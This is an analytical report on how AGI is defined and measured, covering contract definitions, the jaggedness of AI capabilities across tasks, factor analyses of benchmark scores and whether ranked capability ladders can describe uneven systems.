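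The charter's definition was too vague for a contract worth billions. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would instead reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. It is easier to check profits than to compare AI with workers across most of the economy, but profits don't measure how general or capable a system is. A narrow system that only chose advertisements might earn $100 billion. If rivals sold similar systems cheaply, one that outperformed people at almost all work might earn much less.

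In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply. If it had been in place in September 2026, it might have had to decide whether Astra's real score was 62.7% or 99.9%.

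The companies dropped the arrangement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). With fixed dates, nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI to know when the payments stop. Brockman's remarks four months later therefore had no effect on payments or rights between the two companies. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without affecting its deal with Microsoft.

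### Whether to drop the term

Helen Toner argues for dropping the term "AGI" partly because AI has improved so unevenly that years may pass between the first definition a system meets and the last. If systems had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between the definitions would hardly have mattered.

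Toner thinks people use the term for two purposes. When they use it to predict a great change, she would rather they name what would cause it. For example, AI as adaptable as people might lead to permanent job losses, and AI that could obtain its own energy and chips might no longer need humans. When they use it to say that AI still has a long way to go, "far more capable than today's" is enough.

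In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues object to AGI's role as the field's main goal more than to the term itself. They argue that a shared term gives researchers the impression that they agree on what they are building, and that the concept's vagueness makes it hard to design an experiment that could disprove a claim about it. They also argue that money can decide which version of the goal prevails, citing OpenAI's charter because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. They are also wary of turning AGI into a benchmark, even one like ARC's, because developers and the press then chase records.

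There are reasons to keep the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves accept that disagreement about a concept, such as privacy or fairness, doesn't make it useless. A substitute may also lose its usefulness in the same way. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, but concedes that the word is just as fuzzy and works only because such AI is still distant. Forrester argues that the label can prompt companies to plan, by asking what they would do differently if a more independent AGI arrived next year. Governments and companies already use the word, so *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends that they examine and revise the definitions they adopt rather than wait for everyone to stop using it.

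The events of September support Toner on announcements. Someone told only that AGI had arrived could not have guessed that Astra would score 97.6% on research mathematics and 41.4% on office workflows, and the label would have added nothing for someone who already knew both scores. The Microsoft agreement likewise became clearer once the companies removed the term "AGI" from it.

The term "AGI" does less harm as the name of a research field or a rough direction, and it can be precise if the speaker names a scheme. For example, other people can test the claim that "Astra is an Emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's scale", and they could show that the rating is too low by comparing Astra with skilled adults on enough tasks.

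## How uneven current systems are

Toner's case against the term "AGI" and the wider objection that no single level can describe an AI system both rest on the claim that AI improves unevenly. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". There is strong evidence for it, but also strong evidence that AI systems' scores on very different tests tend to rise together.

### An experiment with consultants

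The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues). The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned each to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

One assignment was to develop ideas for a new product and plan its launch. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (D3 Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and that human graders rated their work about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the top half.

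The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required the consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. They did worse with AI. Of those working without it, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and consultants who trusted its analysis reached the wrong conclusion. Both assignments resembled their normal work, and they had no obvious way to tell which one GPT-4 would get wrong.

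These results are dated because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. They also measure people working with AI rather than AI alone, so the consultants did worse on the strategy case partly because the model was wrong and partly because they trusted it. The two assignments show that AI helps with some work and harms other work, but they are too few to show how much work is of each kind.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give a more recent example in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked leading models of late 2025 to write a web app for practising three chess endgames, each one move from checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they usually filled the app with invalid positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would have checked that the app let people practise endgames.

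### Measuring jaggedness against people

Examples like these don't show how jagged a system is overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. (Morris also led the work on the Levels of AGI. The Altman is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.)

They define jaggedness relative to people. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match the typical human pattern counts as smooth, even if it does much worse on some tasks than on others. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. This z-score is 0 for a model that equals the average person and 1 for a model one standard deviation above. They cap z-scores at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that extreme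 results don't outweigh the others.

A model's capped z-scores on all the tasks form its jaggedness profile. Their standard deviation is its jaggedness index:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

where *N* is the number of tasks, *zᵢ* is the capped z-score on task *i* and *z̄* is their mean. A model that is two standard deviations below people at everything has an index of 0, as does one that is two above at everything.

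Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | z-score in mathematics | z-score on visual puzzles | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved far more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

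That fall is weak evidence that AI's abilities are becoming more even, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration. The mathematics test has 15 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2. Full marks would raise its mathematics z-score by only 0.51, to 2.50, while full marks on the puzzles would raise its puzzle z-score by 2.59, to 1.57. A better model was therefore likely to have a lower index whether or not its abilities were becoming more even. A perfect score on both tests would still give an index of 0.47, because people's scores are distributed differently on each.

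The comparison groups also differ. The mathematics baseline comes from people whom the researchers treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary sample. Comparing the models with ordinary adults in mathematics too would presumably raise their mathematics z-scores and therefore the index. The cap also means that a system at least three standard deviations above people at everything would have an index of 0, however much its margins varied.

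The index also depends on which tasks the testers include. Morris and colleagues describe three options. A list of cognitive abilities is short and fairly stable, but it may omit skills that people lack, and success on it may not carry over to real work. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but there are too many of them (one European classification lists about 14,000). The tasks people use AI for matter most to policymakers, but they change as AI and the economy change. A profile could also cover a whole system, including its tools and interface. If users find a system much more uneven than its test results suggest, they may have trouble prompting it, or the tests may not resemble their work.

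The researchers recommend measuring progress towards AGI by tracking both the "floor" of a system's general capability and the spikes that rise above it. They treat a level of AGI as the floor, a slight change from the original Levels of AGI paper, which requires a given performance on most tasks and so allows some results below the level. Someone who tracked only the floor could miss a spike in, say, hacking. A system with strong spikes might transform some industries before it reached AGI, although the researchers think this is unlikely while its floor remains at the Emerging level.

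They also suggest that jagged systems may tend to complement workers, who can cover for the systems' weaknesses. A smoother system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. They call for research to test this hypothesis.

### One factor behind many scores

Evidence against strong unevenness comes from factor analysis, which psychologists used to group human abilities and researchers have now applied to AI models' scores. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest possible share of the variation between models, and researchers report that share. For two tests, the share is 50% if they are unrelated and 90% if their correlation is 0.8, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match.

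Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied this method to 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The scores came mainly from developers' reports and covered 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible results were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough results to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component captured 90% of the variation among these models, compared with 40–60% typically found in people.

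Part of that 90% comes from differences in when the models were released. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, later models were better than early ones at everything. Krakauer dealt with this by removing the trend over time and comparing models released within a few months of one another.

| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Share captured by the first component |
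|---|---|---|
| All with complete results | 19 | 90% |
| All with complete results, trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The general factor still appears in both checks, but it is weaker among the later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. Developers at first all built larger models of the same kind, but later began to use different designs and trained some models specifically for programming or long reasoning. On four of the benchmarks, the share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024, but only four models had complete results, too few for a statistical test. In every period that Krakauer could test, the data supported one factor and did not confirm a second.

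Rising scores could also explain the fall from 92% to 77%. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for a larger share of what remains. That lowers correlations even if models have not become more specialised.

Krakauer also reports that most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated once the general factor is removed, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But removing the factor would produce much of this pattern even without a trade-off. The factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. If one remainder is positive, others must be negative. This alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

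Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar general factor in a larger set of benchmarks, the set behind Epoch's capabilities index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It fills in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. The first component captured about half of the variation. That is less than Krakauer's 90%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the share depends partly on the number of benchmarks. With five unrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture at least 20% of the variation, while with dozens it could capture only a few per cent.

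A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, models may improve slowly at tasks that no developer trains them for.

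The number of factors also depends on the models and tests in the sample. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while one by Ilić found one. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but warned that correlations tend to be higher when the benchmarks cover many years of models. This is because a 2019 model would score below a 2025 one on almost any test.

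### Differences between models and differences from people

A strong general factor does not rule out jaggedness, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. Three invented systems show how both can occur together. Their scores are z-scores, so 0 is the human average.

| System | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
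|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Newer | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each system beats the previous one by the same amount in mathematics and on puzzles, so one factor captures all the variation between them. Yet every system is three standard deviations further ahead of people in mathematics than on puzzles. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each test's average across the systems, which removes any strength or weakness they all share.

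The reverse is possible too. If several systems were all very close to the human average at everything, and their small differences followed no pattern, there would be no general factor and almost no jaggedness.

Real models show both patterns. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology and compared their scores with those of small groups of people.

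In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which moves to a new box each time. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record but had trouble using it. Several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 when it also received the same information as text.

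Format also affected people and models in opposite ways on a test of finding the missing piece in a pattern. People averaged 81% with pictures and about 44% with strings of symbols, whereas the models did better with symbols. The human samples were tiny and the two versions used different questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But if one version were simply harder, both people and models would probably have done worse on it.

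Benchmarks may also understate jaggedness by leaving out what models do badly. Mineault and colleagues examined the tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with their models in late 2025 and found that few measured abilities such as monitoring one's own thinking, switching approaches or understanding people. A factor common to all the published benchmarks may not extend to abilities they omit.

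### Possible causes

Mineault and colleagues think the same abilities are missing from training data. People write down their conclusions far more often than the moment when they noticed a mistake and changed their plan, so text gives a model few examples of that process to learn from. They propose training on recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) also focuses on training. It argues that some weaknesses persist because too little of the adjustment made during training goes towards them, and that making models larger need not fix this.

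*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why AI might remain uneven as it improves. The model places tasks along a line, with randomly scattered points where the AI has the answer. Between two points, the AI has to estimate. Its expected error is largest in the middle of the gap, and wider gaps lead to larger errors.

Suppose half of a bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is in the long spans, so the average that someone crossing it experiences is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Users likewise run into an AI's weak areas more often than they would expect from counting those areas. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer everywhere, but the longer spans still make up 80% of it. In Gans's full model, the gap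 around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap, however many points the AI knows.

This result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Developers can instead look for the widest gaps and fill them, which would make the spans more equal. In a second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans recommends publishing scores by task category, so that organisations can see whether a system is weak at the tasks they use it for.

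An experiment from October suggests that gaps in knowledge are not the only cause of uneven competence. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained very small neural networks on an artificial game. Each round shows a board with four weights placed in five slots. A high total in the first slot turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the next board's category, whose probabilities depend on the switch. To predict well, it must work out the first slot's total, but its training rewards only the prediction.

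The networks learned this intermediate step unevenly. After training, a simple program could read the first slot's total from a network's internal activity for 97–98% of boards. It could read the totals of the other slots, which the game never requires, for only 5–10%. The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predictions were as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position. When they got a board wrong, its total was nearly always close to a cut-off between low, middle and high.

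Tsiokos then trained networks to calculate the totals as well. Feeding those totals into the prediction reduced the number of misjudged boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The training data stayed the same, so extra examples can't explain the improvement. A network can apparently compute useful information without using it in its prediction. Some errors remained even when Tsiokos supplied perfect totals. The networks had only about 40,000 adjustable parameters, and nobody has shown that large language models fail for the same reasons.

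### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Many weak spots have improved, including Gemini's performance on visual puzzles. But systems may be as uneven as before, because their strengths may have grown just as fast.

METR's time horizons suggest that this unevenness has persisted, because models have become far more capable without developing a more human pattern of success. Mineault and colleagues calculate that the tasks leading models complete half the time grew 240-fold in length, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Throughout that period, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. For people they are about one twenty-fifth as long, so people's success declines much more gradually as tasks get longer.

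Stronger models can also be more variable. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct ideas as possible for each of 155 scientific questions. The best models produced very long lists for some questions and short ones for others, while weak models produced short lists throughout. However, a model that averages 30 ideas has more room to vary than one that averages three. The researchers also did not test people, so the result does not show that the best models are less like people.

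The latest systems still perform much better on some tasks than on others. GPT-6 Astra does far better on research mathematics than on office workflows, and OpenAI says its coding agents' performance in AI research is still uneven. But without human scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell how much of each gap comes from a system's uneven ability and how much comes from one task being harder for people too.

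The existing evidence therefore doesn't establish a trend in either direction. Finding one would require giving several generations of models the same broad set of tests, with enough difficult questions to keep scores from reaching the maximum and a proper human sample for each test. Morris and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking. They expect jaggedness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to correct its own weaknesses.

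## Whether ranked levels fit uneven systems

Whatever the trend, today's AI systems are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. The argument that ranked levels can't properly describe such systems has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A ladder must make any two systems comparable, by putting one above the other or both on the same level.
2. Ability has several dimensions, such as mathematics, memory and planning.
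3. Dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked, because each system is better than the other at something.
4. Any rule that ranks these pairs needs weights, and test results don't supply them.
5. So a system's level partly reflects the rule that someone chose.

### How the rule changes the result

Suppose system A is excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at office work, while system B is fairly good at all three.

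| System | Mathematics | Programming | Office work | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | 20 | 52.4 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. A ranks higher by the mean, while B ranks higher by the minimum and the geometric mean.

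The order of A and B by level can reverse in the same way. Suppose level 2 requires a score of 50 and level 3 requires 75. If a system must reach the required score on most abilities, A is at level 3 and B is at level 2. If it must reach that score on every ability, A drops to level 1 and B stays at level 2.

Averaging a system's levels is unsound because the numbers show only their order. A system at levels 1 and 4 on two abilities has a higher mean than one at level 2 on both, but numbering the levels differently, in the same order, could reverse that result.

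The minimum gives the same ranking after any relabelling that keeps the order, as long as the new labels apply to both abilities. But if only the second ability's levels are relabelled, so that level 1 becomes 0.2 and level 2 becomes 0.5, the second system's minimum falls from 2 to 0.5, below the first system's minimum of 1. Taking the minimum therefore assumes that level 2 in one ability is equivalent to level 2 in another.

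### Tasks as voters

Choosing a rule is also a problem in elections, where the rule must combine voters' differing rankings of the candidates. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats AI models as candidates and tasks as voters. It distinguishes "cardinal" benchmarks, which combine scores, from "ordinal" ones, which combine only each task's ranking of the models.

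In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. For an ordinal benchmark, the conditions are:

- No single task always determines the overall ranking.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
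- The method gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Many ordinal benchmarks rank models by how often they beat other models, which violates the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which a fourth model, here called W, joins three others, X, Y and Z.

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after W joins |
|---|---|---|
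| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. After W joins, Y has 19 wins, X has 16 and Z has 9, although X, Y and Z still rank in the same order on every task. Comparing the models in pairs doesn't settle the order either, because X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five.

A ladder with fixed thresholds avoids this problem because a system's level depends on its own results, not on which other systems took the tests. Such a ladder uses more information than the rankings, so it is cardinal by the definition in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it.

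But cardinal benchmarks turned out to be unstable too. Zhang and Hardt considered what would happen if some of a task's correct answers were random. This would shrink the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, and would affect the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of such changes that would reorder the models most.

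| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science. Across the benchmarks, disagreement between tasks correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped. It is therefore hard for a benchmark to both cover a wide range of abilities and give a stable ranking.

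These are worst cases, since the search could remove 99% or more of a task's weight, which nobody would do in practice. But even when every task had to keep at least half its weight, 13% of the OpenLLM pairs swapped order and one model moved 45% of the way through the ranking. This is good evidence for premise 4. When tasks disagree, reasonable people who choose slightly different weights can get noticeably different rankings.

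### The general factor

The best objection to premise 2 is that AI models' scores tend to rise together, so one dimension may be enough for most purposes. If abilities were unrelated, one system would beat the other on every ability in a quarter of pairs when three abilities are compared, and in only 1 in 512 pairs when ten are compared. This happens far more often with real systems. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6 Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of the more than thirty capability tests with scores for both. OpenAI chose the tests and some of the margins are tiny, but no reasonable weighting of these results would put Sol ahead.

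Models released at about the same time are harder to rank. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on most of the same tests, including AutomationBench, the test of office workflows, where it scores 41.4% against 31.4%. But it trails on Humanity's Last Exam and on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where it scores 61.2 against 65.7. The general factor is therefore most useful for comparing different generations of AI, but a company choosing a model usually compares recent ones.

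In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that make a single ranking possible. Arrow's theorem assumes that tasks or criteria could rank the models in any combination of ways, but real rankings follow patterns. For example, criteria may nearly agree, all place some group of models above the rest, or fit a single spectrum such as model size. Speed might favour small models and accuracy large ones, but if each criterion has one best size and gives lower scores further from it, majority votes between pairs of models never form a cycle when the number of criteria is odd.

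The researchers tested this on the results of 23 language models in 57 subjects. The criteria were four ways of marking accuracy, plus running time and answer length. When they compared small sets of models by majority vote among the criteria, the ranking was consistent in 94% of cases, versus 67% for random rankings.

The ranking was always consistent when the criteria were three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when they were one measure of accuracy plus time and length. On formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

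These results are only indirect evidence about ladders, because several ways of marking the same answers are likely to agree, and speed and brevity aren't abilities in the usual sense. But the results suggest that premise 2 proves less than it seems to. Several dimensions can support a single ranking if they are closely enough related, so the important question is how often one system is better than another on some dimensions and worse on others.

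### A minimum on every axis

A ladder can also avoid averaging by setting a separate threshold, or "gate", for each ability. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale named after one that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. It scores AI agents from 0 to 1 on ten axes and sets minimum scores for the upper levels. The table shows four of the axes.

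| Axis | AAI-2: Self-Improving AI | AAI-3: "Baby AGI" | AAI-4: Full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Coordination with others | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Other tests measure self-improvement. To reach AAI-2, for example, a system must keep at least 80% of its original overall score for a week while websites and software change around it, without anyone repairing it. A system's level is the highest one for which it passes every test.

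Gates make a level easier to interpret. A system at AAI-3 must have scored at least 0.7 for both planning and memory, whereas a system with a high average could have a very low score for either. Gates also need no explicit weights, but the choice of thresholds affects the ranking much as weights would. If the gates for mathematics, programming and office work are all 50, system B passes and system A fails. If they are 75, 75 and 15, A passes and B fails. Premise 4 therefore needs only a small amendment, since a rule may need thresholds instead of weights, and test results don't supply thresholds either.

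With gates, high scores on some axes also cannot offset a low score on another. A system with 0.95 on every axis except memory, where it has 0.45, would miss AAI-2. It might not qualify for AAI-1 either, because Chojecki defines that level as having no self-revision (the ability to improve itself without human help). Read literally, the scale would give this very capable system no level.

Chojecki also calculates an index, a weighted geometric mean in which self-revision has a weight of 1.5 and most other axes have 1. A zero on any axis makes the index zero. Systems at the two lowest levels have no self-revision by definition, so the index is zero for all of them, from a simple office script to a capable assistant. In his follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki treats the list of separate scores as primary and a single number as optional.

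### Weights for a purpose

Unlike test results, a user's needs can often show how much office work matters compared with mathematics. A mathematics institute might give mathematics 80% of the weight but programming and office work only 10% each, so A would beat B by 82 to 60. An accounts department might give mathematics 10%, programming 20% and office work 70%, so B would beat A by 60 to 39.

Users may not need exact weights. A has the higher weighted mean whenever office work counts for less than a third of the total, and B does whenever it counts for more than about 43%. Only between those two figures does the result depend on the balance between mathematics and programming. A department that is sure office work makes up at least half of what it needs can choose B without working out the other weights.

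Some researchers have built this idea into benchmarks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a way to combine results according to users' preferences. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses benchmarks that keep a profile for each model and let users compare models using their own weights.

This is the strongest reply to premise 4, but it supports a separate ranking for each purpose rather than one public ladder. A public ladder has many kinds of users, so a level that suits the institute may mislead the accounts department.

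A weighted mean may also be the wrong rule for a purpose that depends on getting every step right. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent has to record a sale and notify the right team. The agent must pick the right customer from three with similar names, use the latest exchange rate, find the company's notification policy in an email, and notice an urgent complaint from the customer's parent company. It must pass all six of the task's checks. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each check would complete the task only 53% of the time.

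Artificial Analysis (2026) scores the same kind of task by the share of objectives that a model meets without breaking any rules. Claude Fable 5 scores 48.6% this way. It scores 17.4% in OpenAI's launch figures, which use the pass-or-fail rule, though the test settings may also differ. Someone who wants a first draft to correct may care more about the higher figure, while someone who wants to leave the agent alone with customer records should care more about the lower one.

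### People are uneven too

Uneven abilities don't make levels meaningless. Universities and employers rank people who are better at some things than others, and the resulting exam grades and professional ranks are still meaningful.

Uneven systems can still be ranked if one outscores the other on every task. A system that scores 90, 80 and 20 on three tasks ranks above one that scores 70, 60 and 10, although both are very uneven. Ranking becomes hard only when each system beats the other on at least one task. The same applies to comparisons with people. A system that is better than people at mathematics but worse at office work is neither above nor below "human level" overall until someone chooses a rule for weighing the two.

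A person's rank is evidence of abilities that the tests didn't measure, because human abilities tend to be correlated. An employer can assume that someone with a doctorate in mathematics can keep a list of appointments, but can't safely assume the same of an AI system from its mathematics results.

Majumdar goes further and argues that people don't meet any formal standard of generality, since human skills are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and people routinely fail at large calculations that machines do easily. This is a good reason not to require AGI to be equally capable at every task, but it doesn't justify assuming that an AI system's untested abilities match its tested ones.

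### When stages form a true ladder

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described the conditions under which a single number can stand for a set of results. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a higher stage also passes all the lower ones. If every pupil who can do long division can also multiply, and every pupil who can multiply can also add, only four of the eight possible combinations of results will occur.

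| Stages passed | Addition | Multiplication | Long division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A teacher who knows only that a pupil passed two stages can tell which two. No two pupils each pass a stage that the other fails, so premise 3 is false for this group and the pupils can be ranked without weights.

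Researchers have to discover such an order in the data. According to passages quoted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, Guttman used a "scalogram", a chart with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer. The analysis ordered both the rows and the columns. Real data rarely fit perfectly, so researchers also count the exceptions. The order may hold for one population and not for another. The encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* says the method works well for concrete attributes, such as how much people smoke, and less well for abstract ones.

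OpenAI's five stages name different kinds of achievement, so they may not form a Guttman scale, in which reaching one stage implies having reached all the lower ones. GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI has published both its mathematical discoveries and its results on office work.

| Stage | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Holds conversations | Pass |
| 2. Reasoners | 97.6% on research-level mathematics problems | Pass |
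| 3. Agents | 41.4% on office workflows | Fail, if an Agent must be reliable at routine work |
| 4. Innovators | New results on the gaps between prime numbers | Pass |
| 5. Organizations | No published trial | Unknown |

Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie close together. It also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, part of which had stood for more than 80 years. Almost anyone who could do that could also update a customer record correctly after some training. Passing the fourth stage would therefore be good evidence that a person could pass the third, but it isn't for Astra, and neither "level 2" nor "level 4" describes its results well.

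The example has limits, because Astra meets OpenAI's one-line definition of an Agent, which requires only that a system can take actions. By that definition the order holds, but only because the third stage is so easy to pass. The office tasks may also be harder than "routine" suggests. They come from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) and are designed to require work across several programs, without telling the agent in advance how to operate each one.

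Astra's mismatch may also be temporary. By late November the top score on Zapier's leaderboard was 56.3%. If later systems become reliable at office work, they will pass all of the first four stages, though AI will have reached the fourth before the third.

AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, is a clearer exception. It helps scientists make discoveries, which fits the one-line description of an Innovator, but it can't hold a conversation and so fails the first stage. OpenAI could reply that it meant the stages only for general-purpose systems. That restriction is reasonable, but the ladder then wouldn't cover AI as a whole.

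Gates can force stages into a cumulative order. Chojecki's thresholds rise from AAI-2 to AAI-4, so a system that meets the higher ones also meets the lower ones. But unlike a Guttman score, such a level shows only which requirements a system has met, not which it fails, because a system that narrowly misses one gate may already meet every other requirement of the levels above. The two lowest levels aren't cumulative. AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while AAI-1 requires only 0.5 on a different kind of task, so a system could qualify for AAI-1 without qualifying for AAI-0.

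### When to use a level and when to use a profile

A ladder is sound if a system that outperforms another on one task seldom does worse than it on a different task. This is most likely when each level requires more of the same ability, such as beating stronger chess players, or when the systems are successive models from one developer. Even then, evaluators have to check, because a new training method could change the pattern.

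A ladder is also sound if a particular decision determines which abilities matter. A hospital choosing software to write up consultations might require a certain accuracy in each language its patients speak. A program that falls short in one language is unsuitable, however good it is in the others, so the hospital can use a level that requires sufficient accuracy in every language.

A profile is necessary when systems have different strengths and users want them for different things, or when a single strength matters by itself, as with the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks rate separately.

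Ladders require premise 1, but some useful comparisons don't, so evaluators can also publish something between a full ranking and a bare profile. Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing a full ranking only if the criteria produce a consistent one. If they don't, evaluators should check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they should look for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and publish that group as a shortlist.

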